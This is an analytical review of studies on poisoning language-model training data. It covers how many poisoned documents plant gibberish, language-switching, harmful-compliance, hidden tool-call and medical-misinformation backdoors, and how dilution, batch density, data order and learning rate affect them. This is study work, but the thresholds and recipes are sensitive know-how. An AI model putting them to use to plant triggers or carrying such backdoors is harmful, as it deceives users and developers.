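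The preference attack used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and always promoted the false answer in the factual comparisons. Of the 50 questions written about each pair, 40 went into the poisoned data and ten were kept for testing. A poisoned model was more likely than a clean one to prefer the attacker's answer to the test questions, for both products and facts. This shows that the model generalized to new wordings, but the experiment did not test pairs that were absent from the poisoned data.

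Forty questions about each of 100 pairs make 4,000 distinct exchanges, most of them a few sentences long. The team must have repeated them many times to reach 100 million tokens. The 0.1% figure therefore measures how much poison the models were trained on, but gives little indication of how many different texts an attacker would have to write.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably persist. Zhang and colleagues added the trigger to requests from a standard safety test and used another model to judge whether the answers were unsafe. Poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning could outlast safety training.

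Safety training did not remove every trace of the backdoor, though. The trigger still changed the answers drastically, often making them incoherent and so of little help to someone planning a crime. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too poorly trained to learn such complicated behaviour. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model would have answered coherently or whether safety training would have removed the backdoor from that model as well.

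### How low the rate could go

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for denial of service, their most effective attack, because each additional rate required pretraining another set of models. They tried 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%, or 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 tokens. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. At 0.001%, it was still clearly effective after post-training in models of every size.

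The paper doesn't give the number of documents that made up the 1 million poisoned tokens, so it can only be roughly estimated. Each poisoned conversation was short, with a reply of 256 random bytes, so there were probably several thousand documents. At 1,680 tokens each, the average length Souly and colleagues later used, the same number of tokens would make about 600.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found an effect at the same rate with a different kind of poison. They wanted models to repeat false medical claims to anyone who asked about a subject, with no trigger needed. They used an existing chatbot to write fake medical articles and mixed them into the Pile. Their main models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% were poison. People reviewed hundreds of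 passages generated by the poisoned and clean models for harmful content.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives enough detail to turn these rates into counts. At 0.5%, a model was trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens, or 262,000 articles at the average length of 600 tokens. But the team had written only 50,000 articles for each medical field. If each model was given articles from only one field, it was trained on every article about five times, or about ten times at the 1% rate.

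The researchers also tested much smaller amounts of misinformation about vaccines. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to the result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The 2,000 articles this required cost $5 to generate. The effect is small compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, but false claims about vaccines can reach people who never type a trigger. According to the paper's abstract, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on common medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

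In both of these studies, the training data contained examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that this isn't strictly necessary. Its aim was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset prove later that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner plants a secret question with an answer that no other model would give. Including the pair directly in the dataset works well, but a developer could stop the model from repeating memorized text.

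They therefore used computer-generated texts that contained neither the question nor the answer, but changed a model's parameters in much the same direction as training on the question and answer would have. They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In a test on the 360-million-parameter model, about 150,000 tokens, or 0.003% of the total, were poison. After training, the secret answer was among the model's most likely next tokens so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10^14.

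This is easier to achieve than making a model give the answer reliably. The attacker must also know the target model's design and train a similar model first, and a standard quality filter flagged all the poisoned texts. Still, the result means a developer who searches the training data for examples of a harmful behaviour can't be certain of finding its cause.

Bouaziz and colleagues concluded that larger models were more sensitive to the poison. But they trained the largest model on twice as many tokens as the other two. If the poisoning rate was the same, its training data also contained twice as much poison, so size may not fully explain the difference.

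### The same 100 billion tokens for every model

The table converts the rates into amounts. The rates in the first three rows are shares of examples, and the rest are shares of tokens.

| Study | Training data | Poisoning rate | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million captioned images | 0.01% | 300 images | Backdoor worked about half the time |
| Wan and colleagues | About 5,000 examples | About 2% | 100 examples | 92.8% of negative texts labelled positive |
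| Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 examples | 0.5% to 2% | 25 to 100 examples | Larger models generally changed more |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion tokens | 0.001% | 1 million tokens | Gibberish backdoor survived post-training |
| Alber and colleagues | 100 billion tokens | 0.001% | 1 million tokens, in 2,000 articles | 4.8% increase in harmful content |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 5 billion tokens | 0.003% | About 150,000 tokens | Secret answer detectable |

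Zhang and colleagues described their main budget as a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the dataset, whatever its size. Their experiments could not support extending the results to larger datasets because, as Souly and colleagues later pointed out, they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, whereas developers train larger models on more.

A poisoning rate of 0.001% was enough for all five models. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, so that rate always meant 1 million tokens of poison, and the results don't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered. To find out, the team would have had to keep the poison at 1 million tokens and increase the clean data.

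The fixed total of training tokens also made the models harder to compare. Only the mid-sized models were close to the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Zhang and colleagues say they roughly followed. The smallest model was trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 14. The researchers suggest that incomplete training may explain why most of their attacks showed no clear relation to model size.

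Setting the poison as a percentage was a reasonable way to test whether poison from pretraining can survive post-training at all. Giving every model the same data also keeps differences in the data from being mistaken for effects of model size. Applying the percentage to a much larger training run is a problem, however.

Nobody had shown that an attacker needs more poison for a larger dataset. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, the poison required grows in proportion to the dataset, and developers become safer by building larger models trained on more data. For Llama 3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 150 million poisoned tokens, 150 times the amount in Zhang's experiment.

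Alber and colleagues made the same extrapolation. In a passage that Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes, they estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This is 20 times their original 2,000, because the dataset is 20 times as large. They estimate that writing the articles would still cost under $100. The percentage assumption matters more for placing them, since 40,000 articles have to get past far more moderators and filters than 2,000.

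Zhang and colleagues defended their 0.1% budget with the Wikipedia audit. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so an attacker who controlled 6.5% of Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset. A developer who adds trillions of tokens from other sources lowers the percentage an attacker could poison through Wikipedia. If an attack requires a fixed percentage of poisoned data, this could make it impossible even if no one fixes the weakness in the snapshots.

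The results on model size gave some reason to doubt that a single percentage applies to every model. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, as Bowen and colleagues generally found, they might need a smaller percentage of poison than small models do. That could offset some or all of the dilution from the extra clean data they train on.

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis had already trained image models on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million images while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. To save computing time, they measured the backdoor by how much more similar the model's representations of pictures with the patch were to one another than those of ordinary pictures. With 300 poisoned images, the effect stayed about the same as the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it held for datasets of up to 1 million images but weakened at 2 and 3 million.

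They concluded that a dataset with enough poisoned examples can grow without weakening the attack. But the result for 75 images suggests that a number that is enough at one dataset size may be too small at another. The models also trained on each image 30 times, far more often than a language model usually trains on a web page. In 2025, Souly and colleagues were the first to compare dataset sizes this way in language model pretraining.

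## Pretraining models of up to 13 billion parameters with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to test whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, regardless of model size.

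Model size and clean data increase together in this design, so two opposite effects could cancel out and leave the result the same at every size. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, while the additional clean data might weaken what it learned. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text.

That gave three dataset sizes for each of the two smaller models and one for each of the two larger ones, or eight combinations of model and dataset size. With three poison counts, there were 24 settings. The team trained three models in each setting, using different random seeds to allow for chance variation between runs, for a total of 72 models.

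The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The table gives the poisoning rate in every setting, calculated from the same average length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 0.014% |
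| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.00070% | 0.0018% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.00084% | 0.0021% | 0.0042% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.00021% | 0.00053% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.00030% | 0.00060% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.00032% |

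### Measuring the backdoor during pretraining

The team planted the denial-of-service, or gibberish, backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had used. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

The researchers chose a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish partly because they could measure this in a base model during pretraining. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that the backdoor could be somewhat useful to an attacker, who might put the trigger on a website so that models retrieving the site's text stop working properly.

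At regular intervals during training, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text was noticeably worse.

Testing throughout training also let the researchers compare models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, two models with the same total had each seen about half of them by the midpoint of training, even if one had seen 20 times as much clean text as the other.

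Because this measure is an average, it doesn't show how many of the 300 excerpts set off the backdoor. An average rise of 200 could mean that almost every continuation became gibberish, or that some became extremely garbled while others stayed readable. Zhang and colleagues had instead reported the share of responses above a fixed perplexity, which is closer to an ordinary attack success rate.

### 250 documents worked, but 100 did not

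With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. Without the trigger, the models still wrote normally, with perplexities of roughly 10 to 50 in Anthropic's charts.

The results were most uniform with 500 documents. In all four Chinchilla-optimal models, perplexity rose steeply between about 25% and 55% of the way through training. By the end, the increases were all between about 355 and 460.

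With 250 documents, the models differed more. The 2-billion-parameter model began producing gibberish about 45% of the way through training, and the two larger models at 55% to 60%. The smallest model began at about 75%, and its final increase was about 240, compared with more than 400 for the others. The smallest model was the hardest to poison, but the other three showed no steady trend. With three runs per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance.

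The tests with half and double the data gave clearer evidence about dilution. In the 600-million-parameter model, the gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the full dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it appeared after roughly 100 to 200 with each of the three datasets. Quadrupling the data had little visible effect on the number required in either model. In the two largest models, perplexity started to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

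The team tested only three counts of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500), so 250 is not necessarily the minimum, although it is often quoted as such. The minimum for these models could be anywhere between 100 and 250. The curves for the largest models suggest that it may be nearer 100, but they don't settle the matter, because a model that has read 150 of its 500 poisoned documents is still early in training. If the dataset contained only 150, they would be spread further apart, and the model would read some of them much later.

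### Why a fixed percentage cannot explain the results

In models of the same size, the attack failed at a higher poisoning rate and worked at a lower one, so the rate did not determine success. In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents among 6 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0028%, but worked with 250 among 24 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0018%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it failed at 0.00084% and worked at 0.00053%.

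These comparisons are the study's best evidence against the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, because differences in model size cannot explain them. If the 13-billion-parameter model had needed the 0.0035% that was enough for the smallest model at the Chinchilla ratio, an attacker would have had to insert about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

The title of the paper says "near-constant", and the qualification is justified, because the results don't rule out slow growth in the number required. Suppose that number follows a power law,

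n = k × D^a,

where n is the number of poisoned documents required, D is the number of training tokens, and k and a are constants. The results require n to be more than 100 at 6 billion tokens and no more than 250 at 260 billion. The exponent a could therefore be as high as log(2.5) / log(43.3), or about 0.24.

At that rate of growth, poisoning a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3-70B, would require about 670 documents. That is well above 250 but still few enough for one person to write. The estimate assumes that the pattern continues as the data grows another 58-fold, which was not tested.

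### The argument that larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that poisoning attacks become easier as models grow. They argue that the attacker needs about the same number of documents regardless of model size, while a larger training dataset offers more places to insert them.

If an attack needed the same number of poisoned documents at every model size, that alone would show only that attacks don't become harder as models grow. Attacks would become easier only if larger models took fewer documents to poison, or if attackers could more easily get the same number into the dataset.

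There is some evidence that larger models learn more from the same poison. Bowen and colleagues generally found this when they fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters, although the trend was weakest for their backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found it in pretraining too. Its main experiments trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. The poison was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate rose with model size from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

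Souly and colleagues use the work of Bowen's team to interpret their results. They reason that if clean data weakens the poison even slightly, larger models must be learning more from each poisoned document, because the attack works equally well on them despite the extra clean data. The reasoning is valid, but they found little sign that clean data weakens the poison in their tests with half and double the data. The 72 models therefore provide only weak evidence that size itself makes a model more vulnerable.

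Other kinds of poison give mixed results. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that random corruption without a trigger, at a given rate, did more damage to larger models' general ability to predict text. Graf and colleagues tried to shift models' preferences and found roughly the same effect on base models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%.

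### Whether more data gives an attacker more opportunities

The other part of the argument, that bigger datasets offer more places to insert poison, is plausible. The experiment did not test it, because the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves.

How much a larger dataset helps an attacker depends on what the developer adds to it. Adding pages from forums and wikis would create new opportunities to insert poisoned text. Adding books or academic papers would create few, and repeating existing web pages would create none, though the model would train on any poison in those pages more than once.

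An attacker needs only enough poisoned documents in the finished dataset, not access to every new page. If the attacker plants m documents and each has a probability q of being included, the dataset will contain m × q of them on average. To get an average of 250 documents in, the attacker would have to plant 2,500 if q were 10% and 25,000 if it were 1%.

A larger dataset makes this easier if the developer crawls more of the web or filters less strictly, since either would raise q. A developer who collects more text but filters it more strictly could lower q, so an attacker may have more places to post without the attack becoming any easier.

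Anthropic gives a related reason for thinking that publishing the results would help defenders more than attackers. It argues that the main obstacle for attackers was already getting any text they control into a training dataset, not the exact number of examples. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

This is a fair objection to treating 250 documents as a measure of the whole attack. But the experiment used separate documents scattered through the training data, so it doesn't show that one very long page would work as well. The number of documents also matters more to an attacker who has to insert them one at a time. Making 250 successful edits to Wikipedia, for example, would be much easier than making 5,400.

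### How far the result extends to current models

The 13-billion-parameter model was small compared with leading models even when the study came out. The amount of training data is at least as important a difference. The team trained only the two smallest models at the experiment's highest ratio, about 40 tokens per parameter. Llama 3-70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter. In its training data, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.0000028% of the total, one fifty-eighth of the lowest rate at which the attack succeeded in the experiment.

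None of this is a specific reason to expect the attack to stop working. The attack worked with 250 documents across a 43-fold range of dataset sizes, which is decent evidence that a moderately larger dataset would not prevent it. The evidence is weaker for models with both many more parameters and a much higher ratio of tokens to parameters, because the experiment included no such model.

The 72 models were also base models, without post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the same backdoor had survived post-training with as few as 1 million poisoned tokens, but that is more than twice the number in 250 of these documents. A backdoor just strong enough to appear in a base model might not last until deployment.

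Some public accounts of the study were more careful about these limits than others. In *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the AI Security Institute said only that attacks may be easier than people had believed. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue in larger models or hold for more complex behaviours. But in a short announcement from Oxford, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the paper, said the attack worked "regardless of model size or training data volume", without limiting the claim to the sizes they had tested.

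The heise news article *Data Poison in LLMs* went further, suggesting that the result made disinformation campaigns such as Russia's "Pravda" network more threatening than people had thought. But such campaigns try to change what a model tells everyone about a subject, while this experiment made a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. False claims may also have to compete with a lot of accurate text on the same subject, whereas a rare trigger hardly appears in clean data.

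### Harder behaviours

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which is about AI agents that leak private data, criticizes a different extension of the result. It accepts that the study makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that producing gibberish is very different from accessing an agent's memory and sending the contents to an attacker. The study does not prove that 250 documents could plant such a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

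*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which shares two authors with the 2025 study, came closest to testing this. In additional experiments, the researchers roughly followed the Chinchilla ratio, pretraining the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, the middle one on 40 billion and the largest on 100 billion. They then trained the models to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

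With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes, even though the agent had 32 attempts at each prompt and producing the malicious command once counted as a success.

The number of documents matches that in the earlier gibberish study, but the comparison is less direct because these documents were shorter. The poisoning rates imply that they averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the amount in the earlier study. The closest match in tokens is 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. With that amount, the success rate for the malicious command in the finished agent, after all the training stages, was between zero and 1.4%, depending on the model and trigger, whereas a similar amount reliably made a base model produce gibberish.

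The base models had not yet learned the format in which the agents received their instructions, so they rarely produced the command even at much higher poisoning rates. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models given 250 documents never learned the backdoor because the behaviour was too difficult, or learned it and then lost it during post-training.

Another experiment used 50,000 documents with the same trigger at each model size. Success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These figures fit neither a constant effect nor a steady increase with size, but each comes from a single run, and results can vary a lot between seeds. In the main experiments, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same trigger had success rates ranging from 0.3% to 9.4%. More runs would be needed to tell whether a fixed count works equally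 well at every size for this behaviour.

Two fine-tuning studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. It counted the backdoor as planted if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

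No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up nearly half the training data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly succeeded, and the percentage of poisoned data was not consistently related to the outcome. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but suggests that the number required depends heavily on the behaviour and the training method. The amount of benign data also varied only fourfold, much less than dataset sizes varied in the pretraining study.

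*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on examples meant to give it a particular attitude to Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which was also 40% poisoned.

That share is thousands of times higher than any in the 72-model experiment, and the planted behaviour was an attitude rather than a switch to gibberish, so the result doesn't undermine the finding about denial-of-service backdoors. But it means a developer can't assume the same rule applies to every kind of poison, and that extra clean data may still offer some protection against attempts to change a model's attitudes.

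## Smaller experiments on what decides whether a backdoor is learned

In the 72 pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues always planted the gibberish backdoor and scattered the documents at random. Testing any other setup this way would have meant pretraining another set of models, so they used less compute by briefly resuming the pretraining of an existing open model and by fine-tuning finished chatbots.

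### Resuming from a public checkpoint

The pretraining experiments used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released in *Pythia* for this kind of research. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which studies the same family, reports that every Pythia model was trained on the Pile in the same order, in 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, a batch holds about 2.1 million tokens and the whole run about 300 billion.

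The developers published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They also published the state of the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to adjust each parameter, partly from a running record of earlier adjustments. With these and the original settings, a researcher can resume training from step 71,000 almost as if the original run had never stopped, and put poison into the next few batches. The model has by then trained on about 149 billion tokens, and the researcher doesn't have to pay for that training.

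Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used the same shortcut in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a partly trained model for a few more steps to check whether ten planned experiments would interfere with one another, found no sign that they would, and then ran all ten in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. One of the experiments reproduced two of Zhang's backdoors. The backdoor that makes a model reveal its instructions worked even in a model with 179 million parameters.

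Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. This is closer to what a serious attacker would want than a backdoor that produces gibberish, because the model has to keep writing coherently in German instead of breaking down. The switch is also easy to score, and a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher.

### Rate, density and frequency

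The team resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and varied both the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The paper reports poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5%, but these combinations would poison 2% to 50% of all samples, so the reported range may use a different measure. The paper also gives the length of these runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another.

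Neither discrepancy affects the main comparison much. As in the from-scratch runs, the researchers compared models after they had trained on the same number of poisoned samples. By then, the models with lower poisoning rates had trained on much more clean text, but their attack success rates were about the same.

The spacing of poisoned batches made no visible difference either. At a given density, the model needed the same number of poisoned samples whether every batch or every fifth batch contained them, so the clean batches in between did not noticeably undo what the model had learned.

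Density did matter, as the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. The team hypothesizes that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments in response to poison. Training makes one adjustment per batch, so 512 poisoned samples in a single batch contribute to one adjustment, while about the same number spread over five batches contribute to five.

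An outsider's poisoned documents would rarely be packed so tightly. If 250 of them landed at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, the chance that no two shared a batch would be about four in five. If the hypothesis is right, each poisoned document has the most effect when they are scattered, so the dense batches in this experiment overstate how many an attacker would need.

There may be a limit to how sparse poisoned examples can be before the backdoor weakens. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The from-scratch runs show no such limit at the scales tested. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, about one per billion training tokens, even though nearly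 all of its batches must have been entirely clean.

### Poisoning at three points in training

A model late in pretraining has trained on far more clean text than one near the start, so its behavior might be harder to change. To test this, Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned samples. The earliest checkpoint had already trained on about 73 billion tokens and the latest on about 298 billion.

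Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, during pretraining. To keep this from affecting the comparison, the team trained all three checkpoints at the low rate used near the end of the original run. All three had a high attack success rate after four poisoned batches. With the original learning rates, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, but the results at step 35,000 varied more.

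This is good evidence that four times as much earlier clean training doesn't protect a model of this size against this backdoor. The result may not carry over to other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* found that sensitivity to poison changed during training, for both gibberish and language switching, but it measured general damage, not how often a trigger worked.

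Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, more than 16 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. This ratio does not measure how much harder language switching is to plant, because such dense packing wastes poisoned samples.

The backdoor was also a little imprecise at first. The poisoned models kept writing in English when there was no trigger, but strings that only resembled the trigger sometimes made them switch languages.

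### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times, and it let the team test a more dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They ran each setting five times and reported the median.

Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack required. The models still refused harmful requests with no trigger, and mostly refused those with only a similar trigger. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of requests containing the trigger.

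Standard tests would not have singled out that model. It scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 95% for the original Llama, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison scored only 50%. Fine-tuning had made both models worse at multiple-choice questions. Each score is based on just 100 questions.

The team repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again mattered little, though this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

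They also used the service to plant the switch to German, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. At every size, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If the percentage had decided the outcome, the largest dataset would have needed 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples.

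The range of 50 to 90 is compatible with some growth with dataset size. Most settings at 100,000 examples had only one run, and the others had two or three, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. It does rule out an increase anywhere near a hundredfold, and dataset size also has only a small effect in the equations the team fitted to the results.

Individual runs can be misleading near the threshold. The 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* also suggested that the number of poisoned examples decides whether a backdoor is learned, but four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training loss, the measure of error that a developer would normally watch, was almost identical.

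### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In these experiments, clean data made little difference to the attacker, but Clarke and colleagues found fine-tuning settings in which it helped the attacker. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write 5,000 lists of numbers while instructed to answer only in German. Every prompt contained the same user name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote it.

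A fresh copy of Qwen trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users, without the instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the additional steps were not the cause.

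In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so those lists alone don't tie the German to the name in particular. The clean lists, which are for other users, show the task without the name or the trait. According to Clarke and colleagues, this contrast lets the model connect the trait to the trigger. Replacing all the clean lists with unrelated instructions eliminated the effect.

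With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen still needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to learn the backdoor. The result supports counting poisoned examples, but the developer's choice of clean data can also matter a great deal.

This slightly complicates the Llama result. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so adding poison also added an equal amount of the clean data that contrasts with it most directly. The 100,000 clean examples were ordinary instructions. The experiment therefore can't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if the developer's data contained far fewer or far more refusals.

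*SilentCall* is another example of clean data making a backdoor more selective. Among models that had learned its hidden tool call, 31 of 36 almost never made the call without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones. When poisoned examples were in the majority, the figure was only 7 of 27. Someone poisoning web text would never face this problem, because clean text far outweighs the poison, but calls made without the trigger could expose an attacker who controls most of a small fine-tuning set.

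### Learning rate and order

A higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. Souly and colleagues varied OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 in the language-switching experiment with 1,000 examples. To exceed 80% success, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. The Llama experiments showed the same tendency.

This change is larger than any the team could attribute to clean data, although they varied the clean data 100-fold and the learning rate only 16-fold. A poison count therefore applies to a particular training recipe. Clarke and colleagues found that even the choice of optimizer can decide whether a model learns a backdoor. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned the German backdoor with the widely used optimizer AdamW but never with the simpler plain stochastic gradient descent.

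The order of the data matters too. In the main fine-tuning runs, the poisoned data was mixed evenly with the rest. When the team put it all at the beginning, training on 100,000 ordinary examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero, however much poisoned data the model had received.

Putting the poison at the end worked about as well as mixing it in, provided there were at least 100 poisoned examples. With 20 it failed, although 20 at the beginning had left some lasting effect. This surprised the researchers, who had no good explanation but suspect that the clean training had made the backdoor harder for the model to learn. Their suspicion is supported by the fact that the attack needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when 1,000 ordinary examples came before them than when 10,000 did.

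The amount of clean data mattered when all of it came before or after the poison. The finding that only the number of poisoned samples matters depends on shuffling them into the clean data, as the 72 pretraining runs also did.

The effect of the poison's position also depends on the learning rate, which many developers reduce steadily during fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues did this, poison placed at the end became ineffective because the adjustments to the model were so small by then, while evenly mixed poison worked about as well as before.

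### Continued pretraining on clean text

The Pythia backdoors faded much more slowly. After the attack success rate had reached almost 100%, the team continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. How quickly the success rate fell depended on how they had distributed the poisoned samples across training batches.

They compared only three mixtures, and the results followed no simple order. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The team declined to draw conclusions about which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest, which seems right with so few cases.

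In a separate test, they trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches, then on 995 clean ones to complete the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further step reduced it less. The model also soon stopped responding to strings that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. The poisoned model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

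Models also gradually forget other kinds of planted data. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted answers to test questions in pretraining data and found that a model largely forgot those it had seen only a few times. Hidden marks in the training data were also easier to detect after training if they had appeared late in the run.

It is unclear whether a long enough stretch of clean pretraining would remove a backdoor completely, because the logarithmic decline was measured over only 3.6 billion tokens, about 1% of Pythia's full run. Developers also can't easily ensure that a stretch of web text is clean, since they don't know which documents are poisoned. Fine-tuning that directly contradicts the planted behaviour removed it far more quickly.

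### How far the short runs can stand in for full pretraining

The experiment with 72 models measured the number of poisoned documents needed for only one behaviour, gibberish, in one setup. The smaller experiments showed much the same pattern for language switching and for compliance with harmful requests, in three more models and at two stages of training, so the main result is unlikely to be specific to gibberish. They also identified conditions that change the number needed, which would have been very expensive to find by pretraining 13-billion-parameter models.

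These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because the team did not repeat any of them on a range of sizes within one family. The counts can't be applied to other setups either, because the 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples, 250 pretraining documents and 4,096 densely packed samples come from different models, behaviours and learning rates. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor only in models trained from scratch, and tested language switching in pretraining only from checkpoints, so they never measured the same backdoor both ways.

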